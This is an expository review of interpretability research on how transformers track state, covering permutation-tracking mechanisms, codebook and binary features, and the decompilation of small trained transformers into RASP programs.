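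The three cups also have a shortcut of fixed depth. Every shuffle of three cups is a rotation by zero, one or two places, possibly combined with one particular swap, and each swap reverses the direction of later rotations. A network could therefore do the following:

1. At each position, count the swaps so far and keep only whether the count is odd or even.
2. Add up the rotations modulo 3, subtracting those that come after an odd number of swaps.

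A machine is called solvable if it breaks down into counters like these and memories that inputs can overwrite. A machine that tracks the permutations of five objects (S₅) doesn't break down this way. Liu and colleagues proved that it has no shortcut of fixed depth and reasonable size, unless two classes of circuits that researchers believe to be different are the same.

They also trained small transformers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, including S₅, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate. But the solutions generalised poorly. A transformer trained to tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even made more mistakes when that number was unusual for its training data, as one would expect if it had memorised which totals are odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences, while a recurrent network remained perfectly accurate.

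*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts machines into four levels of difficulty, which it explains through variables in a program:

| Level | What the program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a variable once | let x = 4 |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite it with a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Soluble (solvable) | Update it from its own value | x = x + 5 |
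| General | Copy or swap variables | x, y = y, x |

Tracking three cups as they are swapped is still a third-level problem, while tracking five is a fourth-level problem. In theory, a transformer with fixed depth and a fixed number of bits per number can solve only first-level problems at every input length. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve problems up to the third level at most.

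In the benchmark's experiments, transformers trained directly on the tasks did not generalise to longer sequences even on the first level, and failed to learn the fourth. This seems inconsistent with the earlier success on S₅, although Liu and colleagues reported only their best runs. Large commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their accuracy fell as sequences grew longer and was near zero on the hardest problems. Rewriting the task as code doesn't seem to help transformers either. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutation problems into program traces with print statements that reveal parts of the state. Transformers still failed on these traces, while some recurrent networks succeeded.

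### Two mechanisms for tracking permutations

We can't infer which shortcut a network learns from the fact that one exists. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this using a million sequences of 100 permutations of either three or five objects. They mainly used Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it further to give the state after every permutation. They found two mechanisms for tracking the state.

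The associative mechanism combines neighbouring moves in a tree. With eight moves, it would work like this:

| After layer | Moves combined at position 8 | Position that passes on move 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 2 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 8 |

To test for this pattern, Li and colleagues ran a model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first move. In the run on the copy, they restored the original activations at every position up to some point in one layer. If the model uses the tree, this can bring back the original answer only when the restored stretch reaches position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2, and so on. A model that simulated the moves one by one would pass the information along one position per layer. In some trained models, the required stretch grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected with the tree. The share of positions where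 linear probes could read the correct state also grew roughly exponentially.

The parity-associative mechanism first computes whether the state is an odd or even permutation, meaning one made from an odd or even number of swaps. This requires only counting the odd moves, in any order. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible states, from 6 to 3 or from 120 to 60, and the model then identifies the exact state with something like the tree.

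In the parity-associative models, probes could read parity from an early layer onwards, long before they could read the full state. In the associative models, parity became linearly readable only in the last layer or not at all. Patching also distinguished the two kinds of model. Both showed the tree pattern when the original and altered sequences led to states of the same parity. When the parities differed, the parity-associative models determined the parity in roughly layers 3 to 5. Restoring part of the sequence in later layers could recover other information about the original state, but not its parity.

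Some early attention heads in the parity-associative models attended mainly to odd moves. In one such model for three objects, two heads gave odd moves significantly more attention than even moves at 90% and 86% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the corresponding associative model did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

The parity-associative models for three objects arranged the six states as a triangular prism. One axis gave the parity, and the other two dimensions sorted the states into three pairs. For example, the pairs could be ABC with BAC, CAB with ACB, and BCA with CBA. Both orders in each of these pairs have the same object in last place, and parity determines the order of the other two. However, any pairing of the three even orders with the three odd ones can be described by either where one object is or which object is in one place. We can therefore learn little from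 the pairs about what the model learned, and they varied between training runs. With five objects, the states formed four clusters according to the position of one object, with two of its five positions merged. This grouping is more informative, because most ways of grouping 120 states can't be described in terms of one object or one place.

Which mechanism a model learned depended partly on chance, and sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the result. About half the GPT-2 models learned the associative mechanism and half the parity-associative one. Pythia models usually learned the associative mechanism if they had been pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Training a model to predict parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative mechanism, which generally did worse on long sequences. Models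 that learned it often still predicted parity correctly at lengths where they got the state wrong.

Li and colleagues warn that these probing and patching patterns are necessary but not sufficient to establish the mechanisms. The patterns show when information reaches a position, but a different calculation could move it there at the same pace. The experiments are good evidence against one-by-one simulation and against a fully parallel solution, which the models could in theory have used for three objects. They are weaker evidence that position 8 holds the product of moves 5 to 8 after the second layer. One could test this by replacing that product with one from another sequence and checking whether the model outputs the state the new product implies. How the parity-associative models combine the information other than parity is also unclear, though Li and colleagues suspect a brittle method,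 perhaps based partly on memorisation.

### Objects in boxes

Language models may do something simpler with ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The models then had to say what one box contained.

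In CodeLlama-13B, an open model trained largely on code, probes at the last word of the question predicted whether an object was in the box it asked about with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for the location of each mentioned object stayed below 30%. The box's earlier contents were also no easier to read in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it reaches the question, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes.

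When an instruction removes an object from a box, the model attaches a tag to the object that makes it less likely as an answer for any box. A machine that tracked the boxes would remove the object only from the box named in the instruction. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict new kinds of mistakes, confirmed that the model made them, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag. The difference from the permutation models makes sense because the text names every object that could be an answer, so the model can often select from those names without computing the intermediate states.

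### Writing the states down

A transformer can get around the limit on depth by writing out each state as a token, as it can with a running count. Each step then computes a single transition from the last written state.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-style models to write out the successive states for three groups of 60 elements. The groups were addition modulo 60, the even permutations of five objects (A₅), and a combination of the even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5; only A₅ is unsolvable. The models were nearly perfect at the lengths on which they trained. They also succeeded when training sequences used only moves from one subset of the group and test sequences mixed moves from the whole group. Transformers that didn't write out the states failed on long sequences, even for the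 combined group, where a fixed-depth shortcut exists.

Activation patching showed that the transition depended mainly on the first MLP at the position of the next move and the last few MLPs at the position of the latest written state. The 60 states and 60 moves give 3,600 possible transitions, 60 of which lead to each state. Zhang and colleagues found that many late neurons were active mainly for the 60 transitions to one particular state. They could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP to a state this way, 79.6% in the MLP before it, and 38.7% in the one before that. About 15.5% of the neurons in the last MLP matched their assigned state's 60 transitions perfectly.

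They also compared the sets of active neurons for pairs of prompts, using

overlap = neurons active for both prompts / neurons active for either prompt

The average overlap was close to 1 when two prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the network contains a finite-state machine. The result does show that the states are clearly separate near the output, but the network has to output one of 60 tokens at that point, so we would expect neurons that favour particular tokens. These neurons are weaker evidence of how earlier layers combine a move with a state. Much of the discreteness also comes from the written tokens, because each step starts again from an exact symbol.

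Three further tests are informative:

- **Skipped steps.** When training examples left out some states, probes at the last position could read the next state and the two after it. The models had learned to make several transitions at once.
- **Wrong states.** Errors in older written states hardly mattered, but an error in the latest one reduced accuracy to 0.017. Training on such errors raised it to 0.896.
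- **Longer sequences.** A model trained on up to 20 moves scored 0.99 at length 20, 0.24 at length 24 and zero at length 30. A recurrent network remained perfect.

The collapse to 0.017 supports the finite-state account. Because moves in a group never merge two states, a machine that relies on a wrong state must give a wrong answer. The model that recovered from such errors must have used other information, perhaps its activations at the previous step. The failure on longer sequences is harder to reconcile with the account, since a finite-state machine has no maximum input length. Possibly the transitions still work but the model no longer finds the right move in the input.

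### When clusters count as states

Researchers sometimes look for machine states by grouping a network's activations into clusters. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested how much this reveals, using small transformers trained on sequences from processes with four hidden states. The method sorts activations into four clusters, counts how often the network moves from one cluster to another, and compares the resulting frequencies with the true transition probabilities.

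| How clearly the tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest case, the clusters recovered the transitions well, but clusters from a network with random weights did almost equally well. In that case the tokens carry most of the information about the state, so the clusters are not evidence that the network learned a finite-state machine. Training improved recovery only in the middle case.

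Interventions gave better evidence that the clusters affect the output. In the easiest case, replacing an activation with the centre of a state's cluster reduced the prediction error for that state from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the wrong cluster's centre raised it to 0.938. The remaining error shows that a cluster centre is only a rough substitute for the state, which is unsurprising because the best predictions depend on a belief state rather than a single hidden state.

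### Codebook features

Instead of searching for discrete states, researchers can build a network that must use them. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) does this by restricting what parts of a transformer can output. For each part, the network learns a list of vectors, called a codebook. It compares the part's activation with every vector in the codebook, then replaces the activation with the sum of the k vectors, or codes, closest to it in direction. Some researchers go further and train transformers that can be converted directly into programs.

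Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). Its cosine similarities with the three vectors are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89. With k = 1, the network passes on (1, 0). With k = 2, it passes on (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). An activation of (6, 2) would give the same results, because cosine similarity ignores length.

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to already trained networks, then trained the two together. They placed the codebooks after attention heads, or after both attention heads and MLPs, just before the outputs enter the residual stream. Because the residual stream adds up codes from many components, it can still take an enormous number of values.

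For its main test, "Codebook Features" trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a machine with 100 states, written as two-digit numbers. Each state led to ten others with equal probability. The paper studied a version of the transformer with k = 1 and 10,000 codes in each list. In the last three MLPs, it found codes for particular states and others for a particular digit after a particular state. For instance, one code was active on the 0 of state 40.

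To measure how specific the codes were, they used each one to detect its state. On average, 97.1% of a code's detections were correct. The best neuron for each state, with its threshold set to find the same share of cases, averaged 70.5%. Single neurons are a weak comparison because each MLP had only 128 of them, so the network had to spread 100 states and hundreds of combinations of state and digit over several neurons. Comparing the codes with learned directions would be a harder test.

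The interventions are stronger evidence. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes in the MLPs with codes for a different state and checked which state the network predicted next. Over 500 random swaps, the predictions moved most of the way towards those for the new state. When they swapped codes that each represent a state together with a digit, the predictions became almost identical to those for the new state. Swapping codes in only one MLP had much less effect, so the network seems to store the state in several layers.

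This clarity came with much worse performance. The table shows how often each version moved to one of the ten permitted states. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Lower loss means better predictions.

| Codebooks | Codes active per codebook | Valid transitions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.77% | 1.179 |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.39% | 1.180 |
| Attention and MLPs (version studied) | 1 | 63.65% | 1.269 |
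| Attention and MLPs | 4 | 76.32% | 1.204 |
| Attention and MLPs | 16 | 91.53% | 1.183 |
| Attention and MLPs | 128 | 95.82% | 1.178 |

The version with the clearest codes made an invalid move more than a third of the time. With 128 active codes, the model performed almost as well as the original, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to interpret than a single code. The analysis therefore shows that a transformer can represent a finite-state machine with one code per state, but not that the original, more accurate network did so.

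Tamkin and colleagues also added codebooks to two language models. In a one-layer model for children's stories, attention codebooks with k = 8 gave a loss of 1.66, compared with 1.57 for the same model after ordinary further training. In a model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles, codebooks raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74. This is about as much as the loss rises when the model is shrunk by more than half, since an ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72. Allowing 64 codes instead of eight reduced the loss to 2.55.

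Even so, the researchers could use the codes to steer these models. Replacing one code per codebook with a football-related code raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%, and replacing all the active codes raised it to 95%.

### Binary features

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises codebooks for changing the architecture and slowing the model down, and proposes a method that keeps the original structure. Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and make only their description of it discrete. In an ordinary SAE, features that are easy to interpret when strongly active often make little sense when weakly active. Binary SAEs restrict activations to 0 or 1, so a feature's exact strength cannot carry information.

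Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, compared binary features with ordinary ones on SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict where the feature would be active. On average, these predictions were at least as accurate for binary features as for ordinary ones, but the binary features reconstructed SmolLM2's activations less accurately.

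The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues gave more weight to features that were active more often. The binary versions had learned some hard-to-interpret features that were active very often, in one case on more than half of all tokens. No ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. The researchers suggest that information previously carried by low activation strengths had moved into these features. This is plausible, and it would mean that using binary features partly moves the problem elsewhere.

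Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent such features by adding a training penalty to favour features that are rarely active and vary independently. In four of the five layers they tested in Llama 3.2 models, their method found more active features than the alternatives. It never had the highest average interpretability score. Cho and colleagues attribute this to complex features that are hard to describe, and report that their method scores highest once they remove some low-scoring features. That is weak support, since removing low scores raises any method's average.

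Cho and colleagues also tested combining several binary values into one graded strength. In one layer, using four bits per feature instead of one reduced the reconstruction error from 0.0110 to 0.0066 and the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841. They suggest that one-bit features split continuous properties, such as colour, into several pieces. If so, finding binary features doesn't show that the model's own variable is binary. The same method might divide Claude's character count into on/off ranges, even though the model responds to the count gradually.

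## Programs as explanations

Finite-state machines are a natural model for recurrent networks, but transformers had no familiar counterpart. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed a small programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), to fill that role. If we could show that a trained transformer runs a short RASP program, the program would explain the model's behavior on inputs of any length.

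### Three operations

A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions, and computes new sequences of the same length. It uses three kinds of operation:

- Select compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition.
- Aggregate gives each position the average of some value over the positions it selected.
- Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there.

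Select corresponds to an attention pattern, aggregate to the averaging that attention then performs, and elementwise operations to an MLP. This program finds the most frequent letter in a string of a's, b's and n's:

```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
share_a = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
share_b = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "b" else 0)
share_n = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "n" else 0)
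answer = "a" if share_a > share_b and share_a > share_n
         else ("b" if share_b > share_n else "n")
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the first line makes every position select every position. For "banana", the elementwise part of the second line produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which averages to 1/2, the share of "a". The shares of "b" and "n" are 1/6 and 1/3, so the last line outputs "a" at every position.

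RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, and whether one position selects another can depend only on those two positions. These restrictions keep programmers from writing a program that a transformer couldn't carry out. A RASP program also gives an upper limit on the number of layers and attention heads that its task requires.

Training won't necessarily find a program that a transformer could run. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens appear equally often. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like those of their program, but they had also trained it to imitate those patterns. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), they found varying degrees of similarity between programs and trained transformers, with only a partial match for reversing a string.

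### Compiled and restricted transformers

Researchers first connected programs to actual weights by compiling programs into networks. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a RASP program into a working transformer. The compiler lists the program's operations and the values each variable can take, then builds an attention head or MLP for each operation. It arranges these parts in layers and gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. For a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x, the residual stream has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the fraction.

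Lindner and colleagues compiled programs into transformers to test interpretability tools on networks whose mechanism is known. However, compiled networks look very different from trained ones. They have no layer normalization (a rescaling of activations that most transformers use), and they use more dimensions than they need because they keep every variable separate. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained a projection to compress the variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. But Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the layers of a compressed network often don't follow the original program closely.

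According to Sun and Toneva, *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts training to weights that correspond to a valid RASP program. Variables take a limited set of values, and attention either selects a position or doesn't. These discrete choices have no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation. Later work includes *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025), which aims to narrow the performance gap with ordinary transformers, and *Weights to Code* (2026), which extracts algorithms from a "Discrete Transformer". As with codebooks, the resulting programs describe networks that researchers designed to be readable, and ordinary networks may work differently.

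### Rewriting a trained transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work back from an ordinary trained transformer to a program, a process they call decompilation. Their version of RASP, D-RASP, uses graded attention weights instead of yes-or-no selection and has a "project" operation that turns a variable into logits.

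The first step rewrites the whole network as a program. The residual stream is a sum, so the program can keep its terms as separate variables instead of adding them up. It starts with two variables, the token and the position. An attention head produces a weighted average of each, which gives two more. The head's attention scores split into four parts, because the query and the key can each come from either the token or the position. A network with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines: four selects, two aggregates, one elementwise operation for the MLP, five projects, and a last line that adds up the logits.

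Layer normalization is an obstacle because it divides each activation by its own standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the terms at once, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation without noticeably changing the network's output. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the program and the network always produce the same output.

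The exact program grows very quickly with depth. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every variable, so each layer's attention multiplies the number of variables by five. If the MLP is also split into separate functions of each variable, that number doubles. Four layers therefore turn 2 variables into 20,000. Selects compare variables in pairs, so the last layer, which starts with 2,000 variables, needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, selects. The full program for one such network has 16,201,616 lines.

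### Cutting the program down

The second step is to look for a small part of the program that can reproduce the network's behaviour. Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection and train the gates so that as many as possible close while the output distribution stays close to the original. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole components, then individual paths, and finally the pairs of variables that select operations compare.

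They then try to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple primitives from a library. For example, "k==q" selects positions where the key and the query match, and "k==q-1" selects the previous position. Where no primitive works, they push the matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers and interpret a plot of it.

They judge the result by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts in training. They count decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%.

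For finding the most frequent letter, the 16 million lines shrink to three. Leaving out the treatment of special tokens, they are roughly:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list means that every position counts equally, so the first line computes each letter's share, as in the "banana" example. The second line uses these shares as logits. The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task started at 56 lines and ended up equivalent to this one. The large reduction therefore mostly reflects how fast the exact translation grows with depth, and isn't evidence that the deeper network was more complicated.

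Another program uses the mechanism of an induction head to copy lists that have no repeated tokens. It first stores, at each position, the token that came before. It then finds the position whose stored token equals the current one, and outputs the token at that position. If the program is copying 14 23 6 9 and has just written 23, it finds the position that follows 23 in the original list and outputs 6.

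### Matching brackets by counting

One task uses strings of brackets that nest at most four deep. After each symbol, the network must list everything that could come next. Huang and colleagues decompiled a one-layer network trained on this task into four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
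```

The first line computes the shares of opening brackets (o), closing brackets (c) and the start marker (s) so far. The second applies a learned function to these shares, and its outputs follow three rules:

- Another bracket can open if o − c < 4s.
- A bracket can close if o > c.
- The string can end if o = c.

The start marker appears exactly once, so its share works as a unit of measurement. Multiplying all the shares by the number of symbols turns the first rule into "fewer than four brackets are open". For the string (((()))), the program works like this:

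| Read so far | o | c | 4s | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the start marker | 0 | 0 | 4 | Open or end |
| ( | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | Open or close |
| (((( | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 | Close |
| (((() | 4/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | Open or close |
| (((()))) | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | Open or end |

A finite-state machine that tracks bracket depth would have one state for each depth from zero to four and update its current state after every bracket. The transformer instead computes the depth from scratch at each position, in parallel.

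The three rules are simpler than the program, whose second line still contains a learned function. Huang and colleagues found the rules by inspecting that function's outputs on sample inputs. The rules explain how the network can succeed but do not predict its mistakes. They are correct at any length, but the network gets everything right in only 98.3% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols. A likely reason is that one extra bracket changes o − c by less than 0.01 in a string that long, so the learned function has to be very precise.

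The programs decompiled from networks trained on depths 2 and 12 also count brackets, but they weight opening and closing brackets unequally and need extra terms to compensate. The network trained on depth 3 was perfect at every length tested, but decompilation failed because its layer normalization could not be made linear.

### Which networks yield a program

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP for transformers that attend only to earlier positions. It used RASP-L to study length generalization, which is success on inputs longer than those in training. One conjecture from this line of work is that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. If they do so by learning those programs, decompilation should work on the networks that generalize.

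Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, such as bracket strings. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They tried many network sizes and kept the best network for each task, sometimes along with others.

| Kind of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
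|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The models did not generalize to inputs longer than those in training on three of the algorithmic tasks: copying strings with repeated symbols, telling whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and adding binary numbers.

The separation is less clean when the same network design starts from different random seeds. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks:

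| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reversing without repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |

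The link between generalising and being decompilable looks strong, but neither guarantees the other. At least three networks generalised but could not be decompiled, and at least three others could be decompiled but didn't generalise.

Part of the link may also come from how the researchers measured success. A program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a network that doesn't generalise gives wrong and perhaps erratic answers on long inputs. Six networks were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest inputs. When the researchers required a match only up to length 50, three of the six passed the first stage of decompilation. The other three still failed badly, so their mechanisms seem hard to express as a short program even at lengths where the networks are accurate.

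### Does the network run the program?

Different programs can produce the same outputs, so matching outputs alone are weak evidence that a network runs a particular program. Decompilation provides stronger evidence because each line of the decompiled program comes from a path through the network's weights, and it can detect differences that don't appear in the outputs.

For example, one network learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols appears twice. To do this, it must find where the last two symbols it wrote occur in the original string and output the symbol that follows them. After 3,300 training steps, its program did this with two selects, one for each symbol, and added their scores. By the end of training, an MLP combined each symbol with the two before it into a single code, and one select compared these codes. The network was over 99% accurate on the longest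 inputs at both points.

However, the final program describes an edited version of the network. To preserve the output, the researchers have replaced removed signals with constants, retuned the layer normalization, and often refitted the MLPs. A good match shows that the remaining parts are sufficient when the rest is held constant. The original network might also use some of the removed parts, for instance as a second way to compute the same answer.

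The 90% threshold, which Huang and colleagues say they chose "based on common sense", is stricter for tasks with longer answers. In a 50-token answer, a single different token counts as a failure. If such differences were independent, matching on 90% of answers would mean agreeing on about 99.8% of tokens. But for a task with a one-token answer, a program could pass while giving a different answer one time in ten. The inputs where the answers differ might be the most informative, such as strings where two letters are almost equally common.

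Some of the published programs also fell below the threshold when primitives replaced the learned parts. The match dropped from 92% to 80% for a program that handles interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts. The average match, though, stayed at 95%.

Huang and colleagues wrote the library of primitives by hand, and one of its functions works only for strings of 0s and 1s. To replace a matrix, their procedure tries the primitives in a fixed order and accepts the first that preserves enough of the match. A different library or order could therefore give a different program that passes equally well. In the published programs, primitives replace only 34% of selects, 30% of projects and 19% of elementwise functions. People have to interpret the rest from plots, as with the bracket rules.

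The next step is to test predictions that didn't guide the pruning. The bracket program depends only on shares, so it should treat ")(" like "()" and allow the string to end. The network never saw such invalid strings in training, so seeing it make the same mistake would be informative. One could also copy the shares from one string into another and check whether the network's predictions change as the rules require. A compact proof, like those for networks that learn permutations, would be a stricter test.

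### What a failed decompilation means

When the method finds no program for a network that doesn't generalise, Huang and colleagues treat the failure as a finding about the network, which may rely on heuristics that no short program can express. This is plausible, since theory predicted which tasks would cause trouble. But a failure can also come from the method. Five networks trained on formal languages yielded no program even though they were perfect at every length tested, and in each case the obstacle was layer normalisation.

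The cause may differ even among these five. Theory suggests that one of the languages, in which the last 0 must be followed only by 2s, has no program in C-RASP, a closely related programming language based on counting. So the network's perfect score may just mean that the test strings were too easy. For the bracket language with depth 3, a short program very likely exists, given the programs for depths 2 and 4. The network for that language might run such a program in a form the method can't extract, or it might do something else.

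To separate these explanations, researchers could run the method on networks trained to follow a known program and measure how often it misses the program. The more often it does, the weaker a failure is as evidence that a network has no program. Without that measurement, failures are only weak evidence, but the successes are still good evidence that small transformers can learn short programs.

The evidence is also limited to networks with at most four layers, each trained on a single task. All of them use GPT-2's method of encoding positions, which most current language models don't use. Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, but they suggest that it might contain small programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a possible example.

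### Programs and circuits

Interpretability researchers more often describe a network with a circuit, the part of its computation graph that produces some behaviour. They usually find circuits using a fixed template, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuit shows which attention heads matter and which positions they connect. It does not by itself show what each head computes, and it may not apply to sentences with a different structure.

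When a model copies a list without repeated tokens, the next token to copy could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit covering all such lists would need connections from the last position to every earlier one. Longer lists would need more connections. A program replaces these connections with a single instruction to find the position whose previous token matches the current one, and this instruction is the same for lists of any length.

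A program also leaves out where in the network each operation happens. Among ten networks that identify the most frequent letter, Huang and colleagues found seven different pruned graphs but only one program. Omitting the locations makes networks easier to compare, but intervening on a network still requires knowing which heads carry out each line.

### When two explanations are the same

The seeds table counts different programs, but two programs that look different might describe the same method. Sun and Toneva propose a criterion for this: two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they developed an approximate test called congruity, which doesn't require knowing either program. It works as follows:

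1. Take two networks and make a variant of each by changing only parts that don't affect its behaviour.
2. Check whether each network's activations are more similar to its own variant's than to the other network's. Similarity here means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat this many times. If the two networks use the same method, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

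They first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for it. One sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Another replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks that no count repeats. Given the shorter list 3, 1, 2, the first program produces 1, 2, 3 and the second produces 2, 0, 1. Both accept the list.

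Sun and Toneva trained 100 transformers of different sizes to follow each of six programs. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs revealed little about which program they used. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between those and the two counting programs. This is good evidence that activations can distinguish programs when outputs can't. However, the 100 networks for each program all learned to imitate the same compiled transformer, which may have made their activations more alike than those of networks trained independently.

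They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. If that holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one. The test depends on which changes researchers count as unimportant, and a high score doesn't show what the shared method is.

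The criterion also applies to the network that changed its program for copying strings without repeated pairs. A transformer whose MLPs do nothing could run the earlier program, which uses only attention, but probably not the later one, which needs an MLP to combine three symbols into one code. By Sun and Toneva's definition, the two programs are probably different explanations, even though the network copied almost perfectly with both.
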